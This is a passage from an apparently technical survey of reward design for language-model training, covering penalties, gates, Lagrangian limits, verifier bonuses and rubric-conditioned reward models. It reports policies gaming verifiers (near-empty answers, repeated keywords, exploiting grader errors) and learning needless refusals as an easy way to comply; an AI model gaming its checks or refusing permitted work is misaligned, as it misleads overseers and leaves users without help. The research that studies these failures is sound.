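| Rewritten groups, partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Giving the critical criteria heavier weights did not help. Neither did lowering the length limit, which made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. Grouping the criteria did help, but partial credit within the groups worked as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single overall score. The results are evidence against scoring every criterion separately and adding up the points, but they don't show that all-or-nothing credit is best.

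None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The group scores are still added together, so a response can still gain by including more material. The damage also depends on the task, since training on writing prompts with a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. A language model assigned all these scores, though on HealthBench's own test its grades matched physicians' grades almost as well as physicians' grades matched each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale up to 1).

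### Fixed penalties

The simplest way to limit a reward is to subtract a fixed amount for a violation:

$$R = q - p\,v$$

Here $q$ is the quality score, $v$ is 1 if the response breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the penalty. If response A counts as a violation, it earns $0.95 - p$, so B wins once $p$ exceeds 0.35. When quality always lies between 0 and 1, any penalty above 1 puts every violation below every compliant response. A reward model's raw score is unbounded, so no fixed penalty guarantees this.

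Penalties can also fail under group normalization. If every response to a prompt breaks the rule, each loses the same $p$, and subtracting the group's mean cancels the penalty. Only the differences in quality remain, so training pushes the policy toward the highest-quality response even though it breaks the rule.

*RUBAS* (2026) groups the criteria in its rubric for AI agents into broader dimensions. A response that breaks any strict criterion gets a penalty score for the whole dimension. Because the dimension scores then enter a weighted average, high scores on other dimensions can still offset the penalty.

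### Gates

A gate pays the quality score only if the response passes. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, used gates to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at Meta. They describe their method as constrained optimization, but the reward in its main version is a gate:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar{y})\big) & \text{if } y \text{ passes every judge} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

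The reward for a passing response is the Bradley-Terry probability that it beats $\bar{y}$, a baseline response to the same prompt. Xu and colleagues used this probability instead of the raw score to make rewards comparable across prompts and to stop extreme scores from dominating. It also keeps every passing reward above 0, the reward for a violation. With raw scores, a compliant response that scored −1 would get a lower reward than a violation.

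The judges varied by task. Verifiers checked math answers, code and more than 30 kinds of precise instruction, such as a required number of paragraphs. Language models judged safety, factual accuracy and needless refusals. Each response also got a score from one of three reward models, for helpfulness, safety or user engagement.

To see what the judges contributed, Xu and colleagues removed them and kept everything else the same. After about 180 of the 600 training steps, the policy's scores on coding problems without worked examples began to collapse. Its math scores improved less than with the judges.

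A policy trained with standard PPO collapsed in the same way. It solved 0.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, compared with 76% for the gated policy. But when the prompt included four worked examples, the PPO policy solved 66% and the gated one 71%. Evidently, the PPO policy could still write code but no longer produced it in a usable form without examples. A verifier catches this kind of failure, which a reward model may miss. The PPO run also used a single reward model for all tasks, so the experiment that removed only the judges is better evidence for the gates.

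*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets a rubric's weighted sum to zero if the response fails any criterion the rubric marks as essential. The sum also becomes zero if the response only partly meets two or more essential criteria. Repetition loops and mixed languages cancel the reward as well.

Developers can still give some reward to a response that fails a gate. They can withhold only a bonus from responses that don't follow instructions well enough, or confine the reward model's score to a band that depends on a verifier's result.

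Gates work well for requirements that a response either meets or doesn't, such as a correct final answer, but poorly for qualities that vary by degree, such as safety. With a safety threshold of 0.6, a response that scores 0.59 gets no reward, while one that scores 0.61 gets its full helpfulness score, and making it safer would not increase its reward.

### Products

A product, such as OpenAI's safe-completion reward for GPT-5, avoids that cliff:

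$$R = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the written content policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe or definite violation has $s = 0$, which works like a gate. Borderline violations get values in between, and full compliance gets 1.

The safety score determines how much extra helpfulness raises the reward. Raising response A's helpfulness score by 0.1 would add only 0.04 to its reward, while raising its safety score by 0.1 would add 0.095. A policy that already produces helpful but risky answers therefore gains the most reward by making them safer.

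Yuan and colleagues introduced this reward because earlier models had learned to judge the request instead of the answer. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic compound when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

Human reviewers compared two models with a setup similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with conventional refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

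An automatic evaluation on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users gave similar results. Safety improved on requests that could be innocent or harmful, and stayed about the same on openly malicious ones, apart from a small decline on those about illicit activity. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

These results support grading each answer for both safety and helpfulness, but they don't show that multiplying the two scores is better than adding them. Yuan and colleagues did not train a model on the sum of the same scores. The safe-completion model also learned from different demonstrations, which included partial answers and refusals with alternatives, and the other model's reward depended on whether it refused correctly.

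### Limits on the average

With a penalty, the developer chooses the price of a violation and finds out later how many occur. Constrained optimization reverses this. The developer chooses how many violations are acceptable, and training finds the price:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[v(x,y)] \le d$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $v$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the highest acceptable violation rate. The usual way to solve the problem is to combine both parts in one expression, the Lagrangian:

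$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[v(x,y)] - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the current penalty for a violation. Training alternates between two steps. The policy trains on the reward $r - \lambda v$, and then the multiplier changes according to the measured violation rate $\bar{v}$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\bar{v} - d)\big)$$

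The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the penalty adjusts. Suppose the limit is 5%, $\alpha$ is 2 and $\lambda$ starts at 1. If 20% of responses violate the rules, $\lambda$ rises to 1.3, then to 1.6 if the rate stays there. Once the rate falls to 3%, $\lambda$ drops by 0.04 per update, which gives helpfulness more influence again. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states the problem in this form but uses a fixed penalty instead of a changing multiplier.

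*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. It measures violations with a learned cost model rather than explicit rules, but the model learns partly from labels based on written criteria. Annotators first labeled each response safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 written categories of harm, then ranked pairs of responses by harmlessness. The cost model was trained on both the labels and the rankings, so that harmful responses should score above zero and harmless ones below. The safety labels make zero a meaningful place to set the limit, which an ordinary reward model's score lacks.

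The researchers wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two. Annotators judged 53.08% of responses harmful for the original model, a small early chat model called Alpaca-7B, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Each round also brought new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the drop reflects the whole procedure.

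A more direct test compared the changing multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Dai and colleagues report that the changing multiplier still did better. This comparison relied on GPT-4's judgments. The tested weights were also far apart, so a well-chosen fixed weight might come closer to the changing multiplier's results.

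The main weakness of an average limit is that it permits individual violations. A 5% limit allows 50 violations in every 1,000 responses, and all 50 could concern the same dangerous topic. With a graded cost, very safe responses can also offset a harmful one. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with +9 average zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) therefore counts a response as safe only if its own cost is at most zero.

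Training may also fail to meet the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model satisfies the limit, and aims to provide a guarantee that holds with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs. An average limit is reasonable for faults that are tolerable if rare, such as a rude tone, but it is a poor safeguard when a single violation could do serious damage.

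A constraint can also limit the quality score. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used constraints to keep each reward from rising past the point where responses get worse. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small older model, to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking or informing. They found the point where higher scores stopped helping, then used multipliers to hold each reward there while keeping the policy close to the original model.

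This approach did better than a fixed weighted sum, and its results stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. But the targets have to be accurate, since setting them 10% too high or too low made the results worse. Finding them took ten earlier training runs, although Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for them during a single run. They measured true quality by averaging other automatic metrics, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not that people would prefer the responses.

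### No signal when every response fails

Strict rules can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If all the responses to a prompt fail a gate, they all earn zero, and group normalization gives identical rewards an advantage of zero. When each response passes with probability $p$, all $n$ responses fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. At a pass rate of 5%, that happens to 66% of groups of eight responses, but to only 4% of groups of 64.

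Combining many criteria in one gate lowers the pass rate. If a policy meets each of 20 criteria 90% of the time, independently, it meets all of them only 12% of the time. In the clinical study, merging all the groups into one led to a related problem. In about two thirds of the sets of responses sampled for the same prompt, every response got the same reward, and coverage was 33.5, compared with 35.0 for separate groups.

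A pure pass-or-fail reward gives no signal when all responses fail or all pass. A hybrid has an advantage once some responses pass, because the reward model can still rank the passing ones.

When every response to a prompt fails, one of Xu and colleagues' methods skips the prompt, and another learns from the baseline response if that response passes. Their main method compares each reward with the average over the whole batch of prompts, so failing responses still become less likely, but it doesn't distinguish the ones that came closest to passing. Partial credit does, but it weakens the rule, and *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that it can go to confidently wrong answers.

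### Grader errors become absolute

One wrong verdict changes an average of ten criteria by a tenth, but it can cancel the whole reward if the criteria act as a gate. Suppose a grader wrongly fails each criterion that a response meets 5% of the time, independently of the others. A response that meets all ten criteria would score 0.95 on average, but it would pass a gate that requires all ten only 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, it would get the same reward as the worst violations.

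If a grader wrongly passes a response that breaks a rule, the response receives the full quality score. Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders sometimes pass a response that meets only one of a criterion's two conditions, or that gives fewer examples than the criterion requires. A policy that learns to exploit these errors can pass the gate while still breaking the rule, and from then on only quality affects its reward.

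A developer can reduce the risk by using gates only where the grader is reliable. Xu and colleagues applied their factuality judge only to questions from two datasets with known answers, not to general conversation. By contrast, Dai and colleagues' cost model classified about 85% of test responses correctly in the second and third rounds, so as a gate it would misjudge roughly one response in seven.

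### Refusal as an easy way to comply

A policy can satisfy most safety rules by refusing to answer, so training with a strict gate can lead it to refuse before it has learned to answer safely. In the opening example, suppose the policy's attempts at response B pass the safety gate only 10% of the time. An attempt earns 0.6 if it passes and nothing if it fails, for an average of 0.06, while a refusal reliably earns 0.1. Answering earns more on average only when more than one attempt in six passes.

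Xu and colleagues countered this with a gate against needless refusals. With their main method, the policy wrongly refused 4% of harmless test prompts, down from 16% at the start of training, but its rate of safety violations rose from 3% to 5%. With the same judges and a different training algorithm, the policy wrongly refused 24% of harmless prompts and violated safety rules 1% of the time. The gates alone evidently did not determine the balance between the two errors. The 4% figure may also understate needless refusals, because the training prompts included XSTest, which also inspired the refusal test.

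Yuan and colleagues instead rewarded some refusals more than others. Their helpfulness score also gives credit to a refusal that gives a reason and offers a safe alternative. If such a refusal scored 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, it would earn 0.5, compared with 0.42 for response B and 0.10 for a bare refusal. The policy may still refuse more often than necessary, but the reward encourages refusals that give the user something useful.

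## Can a preference signal keep constraint-trained models answering well?

A model can easily satisfy a formatting rule by writing almost nothing, just as it can satisfy a safety rule by refusing. If a user asks for an explanation that contains exactly five numbers, a verifier can count the numbers but can't check whether the response explains anything. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a strong open model, answered one such request with "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This response passes the check, but LLM judges gave it 2 out of 10 as an answer to the request, compared with 9.33 for the model's response without the constraint.

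### How training on constraints alone loses the request

To train a policy to follow precise instructions, developers add checkable constraints to ordinary requests and reward the policy for each constraint it meets. This reward doesn't depend on the request itself, so the policy can learn to meet constraints without answering the request. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asked what price cut would maximize a flower shop's profit and also required certain keywords, highlighted passages and at least 972 words. The trained policy kept repeating the keywords in bold and never addressed the problem.

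Other policies become terse. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues had released. The median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. When a prompt asked for a chapter of alternate history in which no word appeared more than four times, the policy wrote only "China" and earned the full reward.

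Released models show a milder version of the pattern. Yoon and colleagues studied OLMo 3, an open model family, by comparing three pairs of checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers. In every pair, the later checkpoint met more constraints but answered the requests less well. That training stage also covered other tasks, so the comparison can't show that the constraint reward caused the decline.

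### A bonus from a reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues measured the effect of verifier-only training on Tülu 3 8B DPO, an open model already trained on preference comparisons. Its scores rose on IFEval, a benchmark with 25 kinds of checkable constraint, and on IFBench, which has 58 kinds absent from training. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to ordinary requests, fell by more than a third. Its scores on math and general knowledge fell by only about 1 and 2 points, so the model apparently kept most of its abilities but gave full answers less often.

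Their remedy uses a reward model to adjust the reward of any response that meets at least some of the constraints:

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $V$ is the reward for constraints and $S$ is the reward model's score. The threshold of 7 is about this reward model's average score. A score of 7.1 earns the same bonus as a score of 12, so the policy gains nothing by raising the score further above 7.

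| Tülu 3 8B DPO | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The hybrid avoided most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Some of that shortfall may come from other differences between the runs. The hybrid's scores are from step 1,100, while runs in the study averaged about 2,000 steps.

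The formula itself may also have held compliance back. Its effect depends on the scale of $V$, which is a weighted sum over the constraints. Suppose a prompt has five constraints worth 0.2 each:

| Response | $V$ | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer, meets one constraint | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Poor answer, meets all five | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Any answer that meets none | 0 | 0 |
| Poor answer, meets one constraint | 0.2 | −0.3 |

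In the last two rows, a poor answer that meets one constraint gets a lower reward than an equally poor answer that meets none, so the policy can gain by breaking the one constraint it had met. This happens whenever $V$ is positive but below 0.5. It doesn't happen if each constraint is worth a full point, because the lowest reward for partial compliance is then 0.5. In the first two rows, the preference signal outweighs the constraints, since crossing the reward model's threshold changes the reward by 1.5, more than all five constraints together.

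A fixed threshold also works poorly because reward model scores aren't comparable across prompts. A score of 7 may be easy to reach for one prompt and impossible for another. If all the compliant responses to a prompt fall on the same side of the threshold, the reward model doesn't help rank them.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward that avoids both problems. A response that breaks any constraint gets 0. A fully compliant one gets 1 plus a number between 0 and 1, based on how its reward model score compares with those of other responses to the same prompt. Every compliant response therefore scores higher than every non-compliant one, and the reward model ranks the compliant ones.

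With this reward, an 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 45.5 to 83.3, while its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of answer quality, fell from 89.9 to 86.3. The IFEval score started so low because an earlier stage, which trained the model on the reward model alone, had cut it from 66.3 to 45.5 while raising Arena-Hard from 71.7 to 89.9. Evidently, training on a preference reward can make a model neglect constraints, much as training on a constraint reward can make it neglect the request.

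### A range of likelihood instead of a reward model

Yoon and colleagues take the quality signal from the policy's own starting model. They begin with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$ with constraints $c$, the probability of a response $y$ splits into two factors:

$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The factor $p(c \mid x, y)$ says how well the response meets the constraints, which a verifier checks. The factor $p(y \mid x)$ says how plausible the response is as an answer to the request alone, and a verifier-only reward leaves it out. To estimate it, the researchers remove the constraints from the prompt and compute the average log-probability that the starting model gives to each token of the response:

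$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An average of −1.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 22%, and an average of −5 corresponds to less than 1%. A bare list of keywords is a very unlikely reply to a question about flower prices, so it scores low.

Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The likelihoods of these two answers, both computed for the request alone, set the limits of a range. The answer written under constraints gives the lower limit, $\ell_0$, because the policy should stay at least as close to the request as it was before training. The unconstrained answer gives the upper limit, $\ell_1$, because a response more predictable than the model's natural answer has probably become predictable for some bad reason. When $\ell_0$ is below $\ell_1$, the reward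 is

$$R = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ V + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } V > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

where $V$ is the share of constraints met. If both limits come out in the opposite order, no response gets the bonus.

The training prompts have at most five constraints, so meeting one more always adds at least 0.2 to the reward, twice the bonus. But group normalization magnifies the bonus when responses tie on the constraints. If four responses meet all of them and only one falls within the range, rewards of 1.1, 1, 1 and 1 have the same effect as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. This may be why bonuses from 0.001 to 1 all preserved answer quality in the researchers' tests.

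Yoon and colleagues trained five configurations: two small Qwen3 models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B DPO. They measured constraint satisfaction on IFBench and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the answers from 1 to 10.

| Average over five configurations | Constraint satisfaction | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifier only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
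| Verifier and likelihood range | 34.64 | 4.59 |

The bonus preserved quality and kept 43% of the gain in compliance. The hybrid's answers had a 78% win rate against those of the verifier-only policies, counting ties as half a win. On three benchmarks that grade responses against rubrics, the hybrid improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while verifier-only training did so in 14.

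Some constraints make answers worse, but that can't explain the whole decline in quality. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, and a judge who sees only the request will mark down even the best attempt. Yet on prompts where the starting model had already met the constraints, verifier-only training still lowered quality by 1.26 points, while the hybrid left it unchanged. On prompts that the starting model had failed and the trained policy passed, quality fell by 2.05 points with the verifier alone and by 0.28 with the hybrid.

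### Why the range needs both limits

A simpler design would reward likelihood directly, giving more probable responses a larger bonus. Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, and also tried removing each limit of the range.

| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint satisfaction | Answer quality | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
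| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Range without lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| Range without upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| Full range | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

The direct bonus produced worse answers than no bonus because the policy learned to repeat itself. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, a language model gives each repeated token a high probability. Since the likelihood is an average over tokens, a long repetitive ending can raise it no matter how poor the beginning was.

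Without the lower limit, terse responses also earn the bonus, and the result is almost the same as with the verifier alone. Some of the inflation returns if the upper limit is removed. The exact position of the limits matters less, since both a narrower and a wider range gave quality scores close to 4 when the researchers estimated the limits from eight sampled answers instead of one.

Even with both limits, rewarding likelihood can preserve existing quality but does little to encourage improvement. The method assumes that the starting model already answers requests well, yet its answers here averaged only about 4.5 out of 10. The method discourages responses that are unusually predictable to the model, but a false statement in familiar wording can still earn the bonus. Language models also produced the ratings, and the researchers repeated the evaluations but report no repeated training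 runs, so small differences between the variants may not be reliable.

### Would a stronger drift penalty do the same?

Raising $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, can keep the policy from drifting into bad answers without a new signal, but it can also leave little gain in constraint satisfaction. Yoon and colleagues tried seven values of $\beta$ with the verifier-only reward. At the highest, 50 times their normal setting, quality returned to its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 before training to 23.00. The likelihood range reached a constraint satisfaction of 28.78 at about the same quality.

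The drift penalty applies to the whole prompt, including the constraints, so it discourages any change in how the policy responds to constraints, even an improvement. The range applies only to how the response compares with the request, and the policy can change freely within it.

### Other ways to check the answer

A learned preference model is one of several sources for the quality signal. Yoon and colleagues also tested LLM judges, adding the same 0.1 bonus whenever a judge scored a partly or fully compliant response above that judge's average.

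| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B DPO: constraints | Tülu 3 8B DPO: quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: constraints | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood range | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Starting model as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Larger model as judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |

Using the larger judge led to the best answers in both cases, and using the likelihood range led to the best compliance. The judges had an advantage on quality because they scored responses with the same instructions that the final evaluation used. They also take more compute to run. The larger one has 30 billion parameters and must generate a score for every response, while the likelihood comes from a model that most training setups already keep in memory.

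The comparison does not include a trained reward model. Pyatkin and colleagues' hybrid started from the same Tülu model and scored almost the same on IFBench, at 30. But the two studies measured answer quality differently, so it is unclear which signal better preserves it.

An LLM judge can also act as a gate. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) had a language model infer what the user wanted and judge whether the response delivered it. A response earned a reward only if it passed this intent check and met every constraint. To measure hacking, they wrote trap prompts that were kept out of training. One asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets, and a policy that exploits the reward returns the word "title" in brackets. The intent check cut the rate of such shortcuts from 14.53% to 7.60%. With only programmatic checks, the rate climbed as high as 66% during training.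 They also found that a drift penalty did not prevent the shortcuts.

Goldstein and colleagues object that a general quality score doesn't separate whether the response did the task from whether it followed the constraints. They instead make the task part of the criteria. Their prompts ask for a document and list what each section must cover, and an LLM judge checks those points alongside the formatting rules. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way kept writing responses of several hundred words. But its IFBench score rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 16 for the verifier-only policy, partly because its training constraints were less like the benchmark's.

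This approach works only as well as the judge that checks the content. The judge accepted 45 of 78 responses that human labelers had marked as failing a criterion. The list of required content then has to supply the missing signal, but a policy can learn to mention each point without explaining it, as the medical policies in earlier sections did.

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used a similar mix, averaging program checks with a reasoning model's verdict on content and style. One model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, but that model had no earlier preference training and so had more room to improve. A second model's score fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

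Developers can also use the two signals in separate training stages. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained first on preferences and then on verifiers alone, and conversation scores were no lower at the end than at the start. They report those scores only for the start and end of training, so gains from the preference stage could hide a loss from the verifier stage.

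## What if the reward model reads the rules itself?

In the designs described so far, developers combine rules and learned preferences outside the reward model, so they have to choose a weight, penalty or threshold. A rubric-conditioned reward model instead takes the criteria as input along with the prompt and the response, and outputs one score or verdict that accounts for them.

*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks who created Superman. One response names the two creators and the year in a single sentence. The other adds where the character first appeared and how popular he became. The short response should win if the criteria require brevity, and the long one should win if they require detail beyond the bare facts. A conventional reward model gives the same scores in both cases because its input doesn't include the criteria.

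An additive combination computes $r(x,y) + w\,s(x,y)$, where $w$ is the balancing weight. A rubric-conditioned model computes $r(x,y,c)$, where $c$ is the text of the criteria. A typical training example contains a prompt, two responses, the criteria and a label showing which response annotators preferred. The model learns to score the preferred response higher, given the criteria. There is no $w$ to set, but the model still has to weigh the criteria against each other and against everything else it has learned about good answers.

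### Sparrow: reading the rules but adding the scores

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) built an early, partial version of this idea in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They trained Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, to follow 23 written rules, such as a ban on threatening statements. Human raters tried to make the chatbot break one rule at a time, then recorded whether it had. A classifier learned from these records to estimate the probability that a dialogue broke a given rule. Because the rule's text was part of the input, one classifier could cover all the rules.

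A separate reward model learned which responses people preferred, and the researchers combined the two outside both models. For reinforcement learning, they averaged the rule scores, rescaled both signals by their running means and standard deviations, and added them. To choose among several finished responses, they multiplied instead:

$$R = \sigma(r - \bar r)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

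Here $r$ is the preference score, $\bar r$ is the average preference score, and $p_i$ is the probability that the response follows rule $i$. If a response follows all 23 rules with probability 0.99, both the ordinary average used in the sum and the geometric average used in the product are 0.99. If the probability for one rule drops to 0.01, the ordinary average falls to 0.95 and the geometric average falls to 0.81.

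People who tried to make the full Sparrow system break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Sparrow did worse on rules for which the researchers had collected less data, including those against stereotypes and medical advice. Apparently, a classifier given the text of a rule still needs examples of people applying it.

### Rubric-ARM: learning to write and apply a rubric

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines criteria and preferences in Rubric-ARM, a system of two models based on Qwen3-8B. The generator reads the prompt and writes a rubric. The judge reads the prompt, the rubric and two responses, writes out whether each response meets the criteria, and picks one.

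One test prompt was a definition of war followed by the question of whether a thumb war is violent. The generator wrote a hard rule that the response must address thumb wars directly, along with looser principles about balance and tone. The judge rejected a response about armed conflict that another judge model had preferred.

Both models train toward the same objective:

$$\max_{G,\,J}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim G(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim J(\cdot\mid x,\,y_1,\,y_2,\,c)}\big[\mathbf{1}[o=o^{*}]\big]$$

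Here $G$ is the generator, $J$ the judge, $c$ the rubric, $o$ the judge's choice and $o^{*}$ the annotators' choice. The term in brackets is 1 if the two choices match and 0 otherwise, and the outer average also runs over the comparisons in the dataset. This stage needs no labels for rubric quality, because a rubric earns a reward whenever it leads the judge to the response that annotators preferred. The judge also earns a reward for addressing every criterion before it decides.

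The rubric generator and the judge both start by imitating existing rubrics and judgments. Reinforcement learning then alternates between them, training one while the other stays fixed. If both changed at once, the judge would have to learn to apply changing rubrics while the generator learned to write them for a changing judge.

The judge trains first because the generator's reward depends on it. Suppose a good rubric leads a weak judge to the right choice 55% of the time and a bad rubric 50%. If the judge uses each rubric once, the good one gets a higher reward than the bad one 27.5% of the time and a lower reward 22.5% of the time, so the generator learns little. If the judge improves until the good rubric leads it to the right choice 90% of the time, while the bad one stays at 50%, the good rubric gets the higher reward 45% of the time and the lower reward 5% of the time.

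Xu and colleagues also analyzed how much each model's updates vary from sample to sample. With a fixed rubric, the judge's updates vary only because its choices are uncertain. The generator's updates also vary because different rubrics lead to different success rates. Under an assumption about the relative size of the two models' gradients, the generator's updates are noisier than the judge's early in training.

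Reversing the training order lowered the average score on ten benchmarks from 74.8 to 72.4. Most of that loss came from one test of following precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. This supports training the judge first, but the experiment doesn't compare training the models alternately with updating both at once.

| Judge based on Qwen3-8B | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
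| No extra training, prompted to write a rubric and judge by it | 58.9 |
| Rubric-RM, whose two parts learn separately by imitation | 70.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 |
| Rubric-ARM, majority vote of five judgments | 76.2 |

Rubric-ARM's single judgments were slightly more accurate than the best 32-billion-parameter judge in the comparison, which averaged 74.0. On a benchmark of creative and professional writing, a kind of task it wasn't trained on, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2% and Rubric-RM scored 60.3%. Both scores are closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to reliable judgment.

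The researchers then used Rubric-ARM to train a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In most runs, the judge chose between pairs of the policy's responses, and the policy learned from those choices through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one and doesn't require a numerical reward.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InfoBench | Average on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval |
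|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 41.0 |
| Skywork, a conventional reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 47.9 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 48.6 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Rubric-ARM, several rounds | 80.8 | 85.0 | 53.4 |

InfoBench tests more open-ended instructions than IFEval, and the last column shows general answer quality. Preferences from the conventional reward model improved answer quality but slightly reduced compliance with IFEval's constraints, as did the preference training in the previous section. Preferences from Rubric-ARM improved both, without a verifier. However, the Skywork and Rubric-RM figures come from earlier studies, so differences in training setup may explain part of the gap.

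Rubric-ARM can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. The judge compares each sampled response with a reference response in both orders, and the sampled response earns 0.5 for each comparison it wins. Training with this reward raised the policy's average on instruction-following and preference benchmarks from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when the reward came from RM-R1, another judge that reasons before deciding.

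### Who supplies the criteria?

Rubric-conditioned systems differ most in where their criteria come from.

| System | Source of the criteria when the model judges |
|---|---|
| Sparrow | 23 rules written by researchers |
| OpenRubrics (Rubric-RM) | A generator that learned from model-written rubrics |
| Rubric-ARM | A generator that reads only the prompt |
| CDRRM | A generator that reads the prompt and both responses |
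| C2 | A generator that reads the prompt and both responses, though the judge can reject its rubric |
| RLBFF | The user, who names one principle |
| RewardAnything | The user, who writes a principle that can include several ranked goals |

OpenRubrics is a dataset of about 35,600 comparisons with model-written rubrics. Yuan and colleagues say it includes a rubric only if judging by that rubric leads to the recorded preference. Rubric-RM was trained on this data, and Rubric-ARM's training started from it.

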